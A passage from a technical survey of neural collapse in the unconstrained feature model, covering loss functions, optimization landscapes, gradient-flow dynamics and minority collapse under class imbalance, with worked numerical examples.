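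A penalty on the bias gives cases in between. Tirer and Bruna solved only the two extremes, but *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* covers every λ_b. If d ≥ K and Kc < 1, the solution is a simplex ETF as long as

λ_b ≤ Kc/(1 − Kc).

In the example, the limit is about 0.053. At λ_b = 0.1, the class means still have equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, but the cosine of those angles is about −0.056, halfway between the simplex ETF's −1/9 and the orthogonal frame's 0. As λ_b grows further, the cosine approaches 0. If all three penalties have the same strength λ, the condition always holds because Kc = K√n λ is never smaller than λ, so squared error with a trainable bias also gives a simplex ETF.

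Without a bias, the class means at the optimum form an orthogonal frame. Centring turns this frame into a simplex ETF, so an NC2 metric computed from centred class means is zero with or without the bias. Zhu and colleagues compute the metric from WWᵀ instead, and for ten classes their version is about 0.32 at the exact optimum without a bias. A network trained without a bias could therefore look uncollapsed by that metric even though it had reached the model's best solution.

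### Label smoothing, focal loss and other losses

Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, extended the cross-entropy theorem to a family of losses. Their condition, which they call the contrastive property, has two parts. The loss must satisfy

ℓ(z, y_k) ≥ φ( Σ_{j≠k} (z_j − z_k) )

for some function φ, with equality only when all the wrong classes have the same score. And for every positive constant a, the function φ(x) + a|x| must have a single minimiser, which must not be positive. This second part rules out ties and ensures that the best solution never ranks a wrong class above the correct one. With balanced classes, d > K and the same penalties as before, every global minimiser then has the form that Zhu and colleagues found.

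Zhou and colleagues show that label smoothing and focal loss both have the property. Label smoothing mixes the one-hot target with the uniform distribution, which gets weight α, so each wrong class has a target of α/K instead of 0. The reduction to one number still works because the loss is still convex and symmetric. The best gap has the same formula as before, with c + α/K in place of c. For α = 0.1, the value in their experiments, the gap in the example falls from 5.25 to about 4.05. The features and weights become shorter, but their angles do not change.

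Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of an example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class and γ ≥ 0 is a setting. This reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies well. The loss is not convex everywhere, so the uniqueness argument above does not apply. The contrastive property avoids this problem because it requires only a lower bound with the right shape. The loss is provably convex where p is at least 0.21, which matters for whether descent finds the solution.

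Zhou and colleagues conclude from these results that the losses lead to equivalent features on the training data, up to rotation and scale. Squared error lacks the contrastive property and needs its own proof, and the conclusion applies to it only if the bias is unpenalized or its penalty is small enough. When there are many classes, practitioners often rescale squared error by enlarging the target for the correct class and giving its error more weight. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* extends its theorem to the larger target but does not prove it for the extra weight. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that several margin-based losses also produce collapse. They also point to losses that do not, most of them designed to keep the features within a class diverse so that they transfer better to other tasks.

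### Which assumption does what?

NC1 needs the least. Fix W and b at their optimal values. Every feature of class k then has to minimise the same function of h,

(1/N) ℓ(Wh + b, y_k) + (λ_H/2)‖h‖².

If the loss is convex, the penalty makes this function strictly convex, with one minimiser, so all the features of the class coincide. The argument works for any feature dimension and any class sizes. The other properties of neural collapse need further conditions, as the table shows for cross-entropy and squared error.

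| Conclusion | Equal class sizes | Feature dimension | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of a class coincide (NC1) | Not needed | Any d | λ_H > 0 |
| Class means form a simplex ETF (NC2) | Needed | d ≥ K−1 | λ_W, λ_H > 0 and Kc < 1 |
| Class means form an orthogonal frame (squared error, no bias) | Needed | d ≥ K | λ_W, λ_H > 0 and Kc < 1 |
| Weights are one common multiple of the class means (NC3) | Needed | d ≥ K is enough | λ_W, λ_H > 0 and Kc < 1 |

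We use the assumption that classes are the same size when we swap the labels of two classes in the proof. If one class had more examples, the swap would change the loss, and the entries of Z̄ would not have to be equal.

The feature dimension d matters because the product WH has at most d non-zero singular values. The simplex solution has K−1 and the orthogonal frame has K. Zhu and colleagues assume d ≥ K, but the simplex solution can be factorised with d = K−1.

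Both factors need a penalty. If only one is penalised, it can shrink while the other grows, keeping their product the same. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* notes this effect in an earlier squared-error analysis by Han, Papyan and Donoho, which penalises only W and therefore has to renormalise the features. Tirer and Bruna observe that with no penalty at all, gradient descent on squared error from a random start typically ends at a solution that has not collapsed.

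## Does gradient descent reach the collapsed solution in the model?

With penalties on W and H, gradient descent reaches the best solution, the simplex ETF, from almost every starting point. This doesn't follow just from the simplex ETF being the best solution, because the objective is not convex in W and H. Without penalties, the result depends much more on the starting point, and the theorems cover only small or specially chosen starting points.

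### Every other critical point is a saddle

Gradient descent can only stop at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. A strict saddle is a critical point where the objective curves downwards in at least one direction, so the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has a negative eigenvalue. Zhu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2 that every critical point is either a global minimum, which has the collapsed form, or a strict saddle. The theorem applies to cross-entropy with equal class sizes, penalties on W, H and b, and d > K.

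Let Γ be the K by N matrix of derivatives of the average loss with respect to the scores. At a critical point,

ΓHᵀ = −λ_W W and WᵀΓ = −λ_H H.

Multiplying the first equation by Wᵀ on the left and the second by Hᵀ on the right gives λ_W WᵀW = λ_H HHᵀ. Let σ be the largest singular value of Γ, with unit singular vectors u and v, so that uᵀΓv = σ. If σ ≤ √(λ_W λ_H), the scores Z = WH satisfy the optimality conditions of the convex problem in Z and b, and the critical point is a global minimum.

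If σ is larger, the spare dimension provides a way down. W has K rows and more than K columns, so some unit vector a in feature space satisfies Wa = 0. The equation linking WᵀW and HHᵀ then gives Hᵀa = 0 as well, which means that neither the weights nor the features use the direction a. With α = λ_H/λ_W and a small number t, change

W to W + tα^(1/4) uaᵀ and H to H − tα^(−1/4) avᵀ.

The terms of order t in the product WH cancel, so WH changes only by −t²uvᵀ. The loss therefore falls by about σt², while the penalties rise by √(λ_W λ_H) t². The net change is about −(σ − √(λ_W λ_H))t², which is negative.

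The simplest example is the origin, where W, H and b are zero. There the classifier gives every class probability 1/K, and the largest singular value of Γ is 1/(K√n). The origin is therefore a strict saddle exactly when K√(nλ_W λ_H) < 1, which is the same condition, Kc < 1, that separates the collapsed solution from the zero solution. With ten classes, a hundred examples per class and penalties of 0.0005, this singular value is 0.01 and the objective falls by about 0.0095t².

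The proof uses equal class sizes only to show that the global minimum is a simplex ETF. The escape argument requires only that the loss be smooth and convex in the scores, so it also applies to unequal classes and label smoothing.

### The case d = K

Zhu and colleagues needed d > K to guarantee that the vector a exists, but conjectured that the result also holds for d = K. Gu and Shen (2024) proved this for both cross-entropy and squared error in *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d = K*.

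For cross-entropy, each column of Γ is a vector of probabilities minus a one-hot label, divided by N. Its entries sum to zero, so Γ has rank at most K−1. Since W = −ΓHᵀ/λ_W at a critical point, W also has rank at most K−1. When d = K, W is a K by K matrix, so it sends some non-zero vector to zero and the escape direction exists even without a spare dimension. A simplex ETF would still fit in d = K−1 dimensions, but the argument does not extend to that case because W can have rank K−1 and then sends no non-zero vector to zero.

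Squared error needs a different argument because its best solution without a bias has rank K. Gu and Shen showed that every critical point is built from the singular directions of the label matrix minus the bias. Each direction is either present in WH, with its singular value reduced by N√(λ_W λ_H), or missing. If none is missing, the point is a global minimum. If one is missing, W has rank below K, which again provides a vector a. Adding the missing direction then lowers the loss if its singular value exceeds N√(λ_W λ_H). In the example without a bias, the singular value is 10, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5.

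Both landscape theorems also incorrectly describe the Hessian at a saddle as non-degenerate, meaning that it has no zero eigenvalues. Rotating the features and weights together leaves the objective unchanged, so the Hessian at any saddle away from the origin has a zero eigenvalue. The proofs show only that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, which is enough for the conclusion about training.

### What this implies for training

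Lee, Simchowitz, Jordan and Recht proved in 2016 that gradient descent with a small enough step size almost never converges to a strict saddle from a random start, because the starting points that lead to one have total volume zero. In the unconstrained feature model, the path also stays bounded, because the objective includes penalties on ‖W‖² and ‖H‖² and never rises. Zhu and colleagues therefore conclude that gradient descent, like other methods that escape strict saddles, reaches a collapsed solution from almost every start.

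They also say that the global solutions can be reached efficiently, but the theorem does not bound how long this takes. In the example with penalties of 0.0005, a small displacement from the origin along the escape direction grows like e^(0.0095t) under gradient flow. Starting ten times closer to the origin therefore adds about 240 units of time, or 2,400 steps of size 0.1.

NC1 has a simpler guarantee, with a rate and no exceptional starts. Let δ be the difference between the features of two examples in the same class, and let s and s′ be their score vectors. Under gradient flow,

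d‖δ‖²/dt = −(2/N)(s − s′) · (∇ℓ(s) − ∇ℓ(s′)) − 2λ_H‖δ‖².

For a convex loss, the first term is never positive, so the distance ‖δ‖ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ_H t), however W changes. With λ_H = 0.0005, it shrinks by at least a factor of e every 2,000 units of time. If λ_H is zero, the distance still cannot grow, but it may not shrink to zero.

### Small starts with squared error

In their model without penalties, Mixon and colleagues minimised the squared error

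½‖WH + b1ᵀ − Y‖²,

where Y is the K by N matrix of one-hot labels. They started gradient descent with b = 0 and with small random values in W and H.

Near zero, the product WH is much smaller than W or H, so they first dropped it from the error matrix. The bias then moves on its own. Each of its entries follows (1 − e^(−Knt))/K and soon comes close to 1/K. What remains is a linear system for W and H, and its solution splits the starting values into parts that behave differently:

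- The part in which the weight vectors sum to zero and every feature of class k equals w_k/√n grows like e^(√n t).
- The matching part with h_ki = −w_k/√n shrinks like e^(−√n t).
- The part that all classes share changes only by a bounded factor.
- The differences between features of the same class do not change.

With three classes, three examples each and d = 15, W and H together contain 180 numbers. The growing part has 30 dimensions, and the differences within classes have 90. Mixon and colleagues proved that everything outside the growing part stays below e^(1/(K√n)) times its original size, which is a factor of about 1.21 here.

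In this early stage, the differences between features of the same class do not shrink, but they become negligible compared with the growing class vectors. Restoring the missing product WH gives δ′ = −WᵀWδ for the difference δ between two such features, where the prime now marks a time derivative. The difference shrinks in the directions that W uses and remains in the rest. At the simplex solution for three classes, W uses only two of the 15 dimensions, so most of the initial scatter can survive. The final scatter is then roughly proportional to the scale of the initial values, which fits Tirer and Bruna's observation that unpenalised training from an ordinary random start usually does not collapse.

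### One eigenvalue at a time

The growing part, together with biases whose entries are all equal, forms a subspace S. Mixon and colleagues proved that S is invariant under the full equations, so gradient flow that starts in S never leaves it. Within S, the features are always h_ki = w_k/√n and the weights satisfy

W′ = √n W − WWᵀW.

For the Gram matrix G = WWᵀ this gives

G′ = W′Wᵀ + W(W′)ᵀ = 2√n G − 2G².

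The right-hand side has the same eigenvectors as G, so the eigenvectors stay fixed and every eigenvalue g moves independently of the others:

g′ = 2g(√n − g).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a fixed limit. A small g first grows like e^(2√n t), then slows down and approaches √n. Its solution is

g(t) = √n / (1 + (√n/g(0) − 1)e^(−2√n t)).

Take n = 3 and g(0) = 0.01. The limit is √3, about 1.73. The eigenvalue reaches half of it when the second term in the denominator equals 1, which is at

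t = log(√3/0.01 − 1)/(2√3) ≈ 5.15/3.46 ≈ 1.49.

It reaches 99% of the limit at about 2.81. Starting from 0.0001 instead would delay both times by only 1.33.

The symmetry arises because all the positive eigenvalues of G approach the same limit. The weight vectors sum to zero in S, so G always has one zero eigenvalue. If the other K−1 are positive at the start, G tends to √n(I − (1/K)11ᵀ), the Gram matrix of a simplex ETF. As λ_W and λ_H go to zero together, the best penalised solution with an unpenalised bias tends to the same limit, so a small start leads to the same solution as a vanishing penalty. If any of those K−1 eigenvalues starts at exactly zero, it stays there, and the flow ends at a saddle where G has rank less than K−1.

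Together, these results do not prove that gradient descent reaches the collapsed solution from a random start. The first describes a simplified system near zero, and the second requires a start exactly in S, which has 31 of the 183 dimensions in the example with three classes. Mixon and colleagues used a simulation to connect the two results, with three classes, three examples per class and 15 feature dimensions. They gave W and H the same initial norm ε and ran gradient descent on the full problem. The path stayed close to S, and it ended closer to the exact simplex solution when ε was smaller. They left open how the distance from S changes over the whole path and how far the end point can be from collapse for a given ε.

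### The central path

Another way to simplify training is to assume that the last layer is always the best possible one for the current features. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, split the squared error into the error of this best last layer and the extra error of the actual one. They found that the extra error was small for much of training in real networks, and they called the set of points where it is zero the central path. On this path W is a function of H, so only the features need to be studied.

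They then followed gradient flow along the path while continually rescaling the features by the within-class scatter. Kothapalli describes the outcome using the matrix Σ_W^(−1/2) M, which measures the centred class means in units of that scatter. Its K−1 non-zero singular values ω_1, …, ω_(K−1) go to infinity, while their ratios tend to 1. The scatter therefore becomes negligible compared with the class means, which is NC1. The means also approach a simplex ETF, because a centred matrix with K−1 equal non-zero singular values has a Gram matrix proportional to I − (1/K)11ᵀ.

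The loss helps to explain why the singular values become equal. With the best last layer and bias, the average of ‖z − y‖² over the training set is

Σ_j 1/(K + ω_j²).

Increasing a singular value that is already large hardly lowers this sum, because the derivative falls off like 1/ω³. Gradient flow therefore increases the smaller singular values faster until they catch up with the larger ones.

The rescaling is used in the analysis but not in ordinary training, so Ji and colleagues class both this result and that of Mixon and colleagues as studies of modified dynamics. Tirer and colleagues proved a related result for a central-path flow whose objective can include the penalties. The ratio tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B) strictly decreases along their flow until it reaches zero. If W stays close to its best value, this also offers an explanation for the steady fall in within-class variability that Tirer and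 Bruna saw in their simulations.

### Cross-entropy without penalties

Under unpenalised cross-entropy, W and H grow without limit, so the question is which direction (W, H) approaches when divided by its total norm. Many directions would bring the loss to zero, and a training method's tendency to select one of them is an example of implicit bias.

Ji and colleagues answered part of this question using margins. The margin of an example is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. When the norms are large, the examples with the smallest margins contribute almost all of the loss. Ji and colleagues proved that the smallest margin in the training set is at most

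(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) / (2(K−1)√n),

with equality only for collapsed solutions with ‖W‖ = ‖H‖. Collapse therefore gives the largest margin for a given total norm. Equivalently, it minimises ½‖W‖² + ½‖H‖² among all solutions whose margins are at least 1.

They then connected gradient flow to this constrained problem, using earlier work by Lyu and Li on networks whose outputs scale with their parameters. Suppose the loss, summed over all examples, falls below log 2 at some time. Every example then has a probability above one half for its correct class, so the classifier makes no training errors. Under this condition, any limiting direction of (W, H) is the direction of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the constrained problem. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, but because the problem is not convex, it may not be a global minimum.

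Ji and colleagues give an example with four classes and one training example per class. The weight vectors are

(1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1),

and the features are the same. These vectors are the corners of a square. The scores of the first example are (2, −2, 0, 0), so its margin is 2, whereas the bound for the same norm is 8/3. The gradient is parallel to the point itself, so gradient flow only enlarges the square and never changes its shape.

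Bending the square arrangement slightly is enough to improve it. If we add β(1, 1, 1, 1) to the first two vectors for a small β, subtract it from the other two, and rescale everything to the original norm, one pair of opposite corners of the square rises and the other pair falls. The smallest margin increases, and at β = ½ the four vectors form a regular tetrahedron with a margin of 8/3. Ji and colleagues proved that every point other than a collapsed one with ‖W‖ = ‖H‖ has such a direction, along which the loss falls without a first-order change in the norm.

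From this they conclude that gradient flow reaches only collapsed directions, and that collapse comes from gradient descent and the loss, not from explicit penalties. Their theorems support a slightly weaker claim. The usual results on avoiding saddles concern points at a finite distance, but here the flow would approach the non-collapsed directions at infinity, where the gradient tends to zero. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, point out that the KKT result doesn't establish which KKT point the flow approaches, or whether it might remain near a saddle indefinitely.

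### A start that keeps the singular vectors fixed

Garrod and colleagues closed this gap for a special family of starting points. With squared error, if W and H start with the same singular vectors as the label matrix, those vectors stay fixed and each singular value follows its own logistic curve. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli introduced this method for linear networks. The method normally fails for cross-entropy because of the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Applying the softmax to every column of a matrix usually changes the matrix's singular vectors.

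Garrod and colleagues found a set of singular vectors that the softmax preserves. A Hadamard matrix contains only 1 and −1 and has perpendicular rows. They use a standard construction by Sylvester, which exists when K is a power of two. For K = 4 its rows are

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1).

If these rows, scaled to unit length, are the singular vectors on both sides of the matrix of class scores, its columns have the form

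(p, q, r, s), (q, p, s, r), (r, s, p, q) and (s, r, q, p).

Each column of the logit matrix contains the same four numbers in a different order. The softmax replaces them with the same four probabilities in every column, arranged in the same pattern. Every matrix with this pattern has the Hadamard rows as eigenvectors. Gradient descent therefore changes the singular values of W and H but not their singular vectors.

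This separates the singular vectors from the singular values, but the values still affect one another. Suppose W and H start with equal singular values, and let a_1, a_2 and a_3 be the rescaled singular values of the score matrix for four classes. A fourth, which belongs to the all-ones vector, has no effect on the loss. The correct class then leads the other three by

x_1 = 2(a_2 + a_3), x_2 = 2(a_1 + a_3) and x_3 = 2(a_1 + a_2),

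and the first singular value changes at the rate

a_1′ = 2a_1 (e^(−x_2) + e^(−x_3)) / (1 + e^(−x_1) + e^(−x_2) + e^(−x_3)).

The other two equations have the same form. Each singular value grows in proportion to its size, and grows faster when the leads it contributes to are small. Three equal values give a simplex ETF, while two equal values and a zero give the square from Ji and colleagues.

To prove convergence, Garrod and colleagues divide the K−1 singular values by their sum, which gives positive fractions â_i that add up to 1. They compare these with equal fractions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

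D_KL = −log(K−1) − (1/(K−1)) Σ_i log â_i.

It is zero only when all the fractions are equal, which is the simplex ETF. Its derivative is a positive factor times

Σ_ij (x_i − x_j)(e^(−x_i) − e^(−x_j)).

Because e^(−x) decreases with x, the two brackets in each term have opposite signs unless x_i = x_j. The divergence therefore falls steadily for every K that is a power of two, and the direction of (W, H) converges to collapse if all K−1 singular values start above zero. Garrod and colleagues describe this as the first proof that gradient flow on unpenalised cross-entropy leads to neural collapse with more than two classes.

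### Convergence can be extremely slow

The proof guarantees a limit but not a useful rate, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the norms grow. If the four-class equations start at (1, 1, 0.001), close to the square, the first two values stay equal, and we can call both s. The equations imply that a_3 never exceeds 0.001s², so s has to reach 100 before a_3 can reach a tenth of s. But s grows at a rate below 4se^(−2s), so reaching 100 takes more than 10^80 units of time. In practice, a network that started there would keep its square arrangement permanently.

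Other measures of distance from collapse can increase on the way to it. Garrod and colleagues showed that the sum of squared differences between the fractions â_i and 1/(K−1) always falls for two or four classes, but rises from some starting points when there are eight or more. In their example with eight classes, four singular values start at 1 and three at 0.001. The measure falls briefly, then rises for the rest of the simulation, because the path first approaches a saddle with fewer dimensions and unequal singular values. The measure does not rise if gradient flow adjusts the scores directly instead of through the product WH, so the factorisation causes the increase.

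### Random small starts with cross-entropy

Ordinary training does not start from Hadamard matrices, and Ji and colleagues saw only steady progress when they trained a ResNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without weight decay. Garrod and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the starting values. They drew W and H from Gaussian distributions with scale ε. When the scores are small, every class has a probability close to 1/K, so cross-entropy leads to almost the same linear system as squared error does once the bias has settled. The part with zero-sum weights and matching features again grows like e^(√n t).

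At time log(1/ε)/(2√n), this part has grown from about ε to about √ε, while the rest is still of order ε. Garrod and colleagues proved that the matrix of class scores is then approximately proportional to

PXXᵀP, with P = I − (1/K)11ᵀ,

where X is a K by d matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers. For large d, XXᵀ/d is close to the identity, which leaves P, the pattern of a simplex ETF. With d = 512, its entries typically differ from those of the identity by about 0.04 to 0.06. A small start in a wide model therefore brings the scores close to the simplex before the singular values begin to interact strongly.

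This theorem covers only the early stage. The convergence proof for the later stage requires Hadamard singular vectors, which a Gaussian start does not have. Convergence from random starts therefore remains unproved for unpenalised cross-entropy with more than two classes.

Simulations suggest that gradient descent does reach the collapsed solution. Garrod and colleagues ran it ten times with four classes, four feature dimensions and one example per class, using both Hadamard and random starts. Both led to the simplex. For roughly the first thousand steps, the loss hardly changed while the runs from random starts turned towards the right subspace. The loss then dropped sharply, and the singular values slowly became equal. From random starts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence fluctuated during the first stage, so its steady fall is specific to the Hadamard start. The two kinds of run also matched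 less closely as the number of classes rose to 16.

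## What does the model predict for unequal classes, many classes and other targets?

Most training sets have more examples of some classes than of others. Language models choose among far more outputs than they have feature dimensions, and some networks predict numbers instead of classes. The unconstrained feature model can describe all these cases if we change the label matrix or the dimension d. At the optimum, examples with the same target usually still share one feature, but these features usually no longer form a simplex ETF.

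### Unequal classes under squared error

Squared error without a bias shows the effect of class size most simply. If class k has n_k examples, the label matrix has one singular value √n_k for each class. As with equal classes, the penalties reduce every singular value by Nλ_Z, where λ_Z is short for √(λ_W λ_H). The correct class therefore gets the score

1 − Nλ_Z/√n_k,

or zero if this is negative, and every wrong class gets zero.

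Suppose five classes have 500 examples each and five have 100, so that N = 3,000. With λ_Z = 0.001, the score for the correct class is 0.87 for the large classes and 0.70 for the small ones. The class means are still at right angles, but their lengths differ. At λ_Z = 0.0033, the small classes' score falls to zero and their features become zero, while the large classes still have a score of about 0.55. Cross-entropy has a similar threshold, although its geometry is more complicated.

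### Minority collapse

Fang and colleagues discovered the effect for cross-entropy in their layer-peeled model. They divided the classes into K_A common ones with n_A examples each and K_B rare ones with n_B examples each, and increased the imbalance ratio R = n_A/n_B. The angles between the weight vectors of the rare classes shrank as R grew. Above a certain ratio these vectors coincided, so the classifier gave all the rare classes the same probability. They named this minority collapse. They proved only that the rare classes' weight vectors merge as R goes to infinity, and found the finite threshold by solving the model numerically.

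Fang and colleagues also tested the prediction on VGG and ResNet networks. In one experiment, they trained a VGG-13 on subsets of CIFAR-10 with seven common classes of 5,000 images each and three rare classes, using weight decay of 5 × 10⁻³ or 5 × 10⁻⁴. The model closely predicted the ratio at which the rare classes' weight vectors became parallel. They took the bounds E_W and E_H from the trained networks, so the prediction did not rely on the data alone.

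In the model, oversampling the rare classes restores the simplex ETF. Repeating each rare example R times in the loss gives all classes equal weight in it. The bound on the features already weights the classes equally, so the optimisation problem becomes the balanced one. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, oversampling of this kind improved the networks' accuracy on the rare classes.

### The exact threshold

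Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold for the version with penalties. The rare classes merge when

λ_Z > √n_B / N.

Rare classes merge when separating them would raise the penalty more than it lowers the loss. Suppose the rare classes have merged and we separate them slightly. We choose one number u_k for each rare class, with the numbers summing to zero and their squares summing to 1. Then, for a small t, we add t u_j u_k/√n_B to the score of rare class j on every example of rare class k. To first order, this lowers the average loss by t√n_B/N. It also adds a new singular value t to the score matrix, which raises the penalty by λ_Z t. Separating the classes therefore lowers the sum of loss and penalty only if √n_B/N is larger than λ_Z.

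With equal classes, this is the familiar condition Kc < 1. With unequal classes, adding common examples can make the rare classes merge even if n_B stays the same, because each rare example then counts for less in the average loss while the penalty on its feature does not change. In terms of the imbalance ratio, merging starts at

R = (1/K_A) (1/(λ_Z √n_B) − K_B).

The level of imbalance that causes minority collapse depends on λ_Z. With five common classes, five rare classes and n_B = 100, the rare classes merge at an imbalance ratio of 3 when λ_Z = 0.005 and at a ratio of 199 when λ_Z = 0.0001.

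Just above the threshold, the rare classes share one nonzero vector of scores. As λ_Z increases further, this vector becomes zero. Above √n_A/N, the scores of the common classes are zero too, which Hong and Ling call complete collapse.

They tested both thresholds with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 500 images in each common class and 100 in each rare class. They turned off ordinary weight decay and penalised the last-layer features directly, as in the model. They made the penalties ten times weaker at the start of training so that the features would not vanish immediately. The table gives the values of λ_Z at which the classes merged.

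| Common and rare classes | Rare classes merge: model | Rare classes merge: network | All classes merge: model | All classes merge: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.0033 | About 0.0033 | 0.0075 | At or below 0.0069 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.0045 | About 0.0045 | 0.0102 | Between 0.0086 and 0.0094 |

(For the first row, the paper prints the two values for complete collapse ten times too large.) The threshold for the rare classes fits well, but the networks' scores for all classes reached zero earlier than the model predicts. Hong and Ling also saw no clear sign of the intermediate stage in which only the rare classes have zero scores. With weaker penalties and three class sizes, they compared the full score matrix with the model's solution. The relative error was about 0.04 for a VGG-13 and about 0.1 for a VGG-11 trained on more unequal classes.

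### Unequal classes that remain separate

A network that classifies every training example correctly cannot have merged any classes. To describe such networks, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (*Imbalance Trouble*, 2022) studied the limit in which the penalties go to zero. They solved the problem of minimising ½‖W‖² + ½‖H‖² with all margins at least 1, which Ji and colleagues had connected to unpenalised training.

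When d ≥ K−1, all common classes have one size and all rare classes have another, the best scores in each column are 1 − 1/K for the correct class and −1/K for every wrong class. Thrampoulidis and colleagues call this matrix of scores, Ẑ, the simplex-encoded label matrix, because it is the one-hot label matrix with 1/K subtracted from every entry. For example, with two classes of 50 examples and two of 5, each of the 110 columns contains one 0.75 and three entries of −0.25.

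To prove this, Thrampoulidis and colleagues rewrote the problem as minimising the nuclear norm of Z under the margin constraints. This convex problem has a dual, a maximisation problem whose solution can certify the minimum. The singular vectors of Ẑ give a candidate for this certificate. The proof requires its entries to be strictly positive for the correct class and strictly negative for all the others, which they verified by computing the singular vectors explicitly. The strict signs force every margin to be exactly 1, which leaves Ẑ as the only solution.

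The scores are therefore equally symmetric at every level of imbalance, but the weights and features are not. They satisfy

WWᵀ = (ẐẐᵀ)^(1/2) and HᵀH = (ẐᵀẐ)^(1/2),

and a common class contributes more columns to Ẑ than a rare one. Suppose half the classes are common. In units of the rare class size, ẐẐᵀ has the eigenvalue R for differences between common classes, 1 for differences between rare classes, and (R+1)/2 for the contrast between the two groups. The square root turns these into √R, 1 and s = √((R+1)/2). It follows that the cosine between the weight vectors of two rare classes is

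(s − 2)/(s + K − 2).

For R = 1 this is −1/(K−1), as in the simplex ETF. The table gives the predictions for ten classes.

| Imbalance ratio R | Cosine between rare classes | Cosine between common classes | Length of common weight vectors relative to rare ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.03 | −0.14 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.34 | −0.15 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | −0.15 | 3.0 |

The features differ in length in the opposite direction. At R = 100, the features of the rare classes are about three times as long as those of the common classes, so the weights and class means are no longer equal up to a single scaling factor, and NC3 fails. As R increases, the rare classes' weight vectors move closer together, but they merge only in the limit. This agrees with Hong and Ling's threshold, which goes to infinity as the penalties go to zero.

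The penalties change only the scale of the solution when the classes are equal, but they also change its shape when there are more than two unequal classes. At any multiple of Ẑ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is proportional to Ẑ. At a penalised optimum, this gradient must have the same singular value, λ_Z, in every direction that the scores use. The singular values of Ẑ are not all equal when the classes are unequal, so no positive penalty gives exactly the geometry of Ẑ. Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved that the penalised solutions approach this geometry as the penalty goes to zero. In their numerical solutions, they do so slowly, especially when R is large.

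They then trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using ordinary weight decay and ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 100. Half the classes were rare, and every training set had 25,250 images. The networks moved closer to the predicted geometry during training and stayed closer to it than to the simplex ETF. The fit was worse at a ratio of 100, and worse for the features than for the weights. Both problems also appeared when they trained the unconstrained feature model by stochastic gradient descent for 100,000 epochs, so the early layers that the model omits are not the only cause. It is still a conjecture that gradient descent on the model always approaches this geometry.

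Hong and Ling studied another limit, in which all classes grow while R and Nλ_Z stay fixed. They proved that the score vectors approach a simplex ETF, with an error of order 1/log N, and stated that the weights and class means do too. This second claim conflicts with the formula for WWᵀ, because symmetric scores still give asymmetric weights when R is not 1. In their test case of ten classes and a ratio of 2, the cosines between weight vectors should approach −0.13 for the common classes and −0.08 for the rare ones, rather than the simplex ETF value of −1/9. Their experiment measured only the score vectors, whose cosines did move towards −1/9.

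### Unequal classes with non-negative features

Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, required every feature entry to be non-negative and left out the bias. This makes the problem easier to solve than allowing negative entries. If d ≥ K, the class means are at right angles for any class sizes, and the margin M_k of each class can be calculated separately.

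The best scores for class k are M_k(1 − 1/K) for the correct class and −M_k/K for the others. Producing them costs a penalty of λ_Z √(n_k (K−1)/K) M_k. The best margin therefore minimises

(n_k/N) log(1 + (K−1)e^(−M_k)) + λ_Z √(n_k (K−1)/K) M_k.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

M_k = log( (K−1)(1/x_k − 1) ), with x_k = Nλ_Z √((K−1)/K) / √n_k.

If this number is negative or undefined, M_k is zero. The other classes affect M_k only through K and N.

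With five classes of 500 examples, five of 100, and λ_Z = 0.001, the margin is 4.12 for the large classes and 3.12 for the small ones, and the small classes' features are about 1.3 times as long as the large classes' features. At λ_Z = 0.003, the small classes' margin drops to 0.43, and the large classes' features are about 1.7 times as long as the small classes' features. Rare classes can therefore have longer or shorter features than common ones, depending on the penalty, but their weight vectors are never longer.

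Class k vanishes when

λ_Z ≥ √((K−1)/K) · √n_k / N,

which is Hong and Ling's threshold multiplied by a factor slightly below 1. If the classes have many different sizes, they vanish one after another, from smallest to largest, as the penalty increases. The ResNet features in Hong and Ling's test were also non-negative. For the two rows of their table, the new formula predicts complete collapse at 0.0071 and 0.0096. These values are closer to the networks' behaviour than the original predictions, but still too high.

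Dang and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18 on unequal parts of four image datasets. Class sizes ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and from 100 to 500 on CIFAR-100. Their measures of distance from the predicted geometry fell to small values. They too penalised the features directly, so the experiment supports the formula under conditions close to the model, but is weaker evidence for it under ordinary weight decay.

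### More classes than dimensions

If d is smaller than K−1, a simplex ETF does not fit, and the best arrangement has to balance the separation of some classes against that of others. Jiang and colleagues studied this case in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023), fixing all features and weight vectors at length 1. They divided the scores by a temperature τ before the softmax. A low temperature has the same effect as long features and weights.

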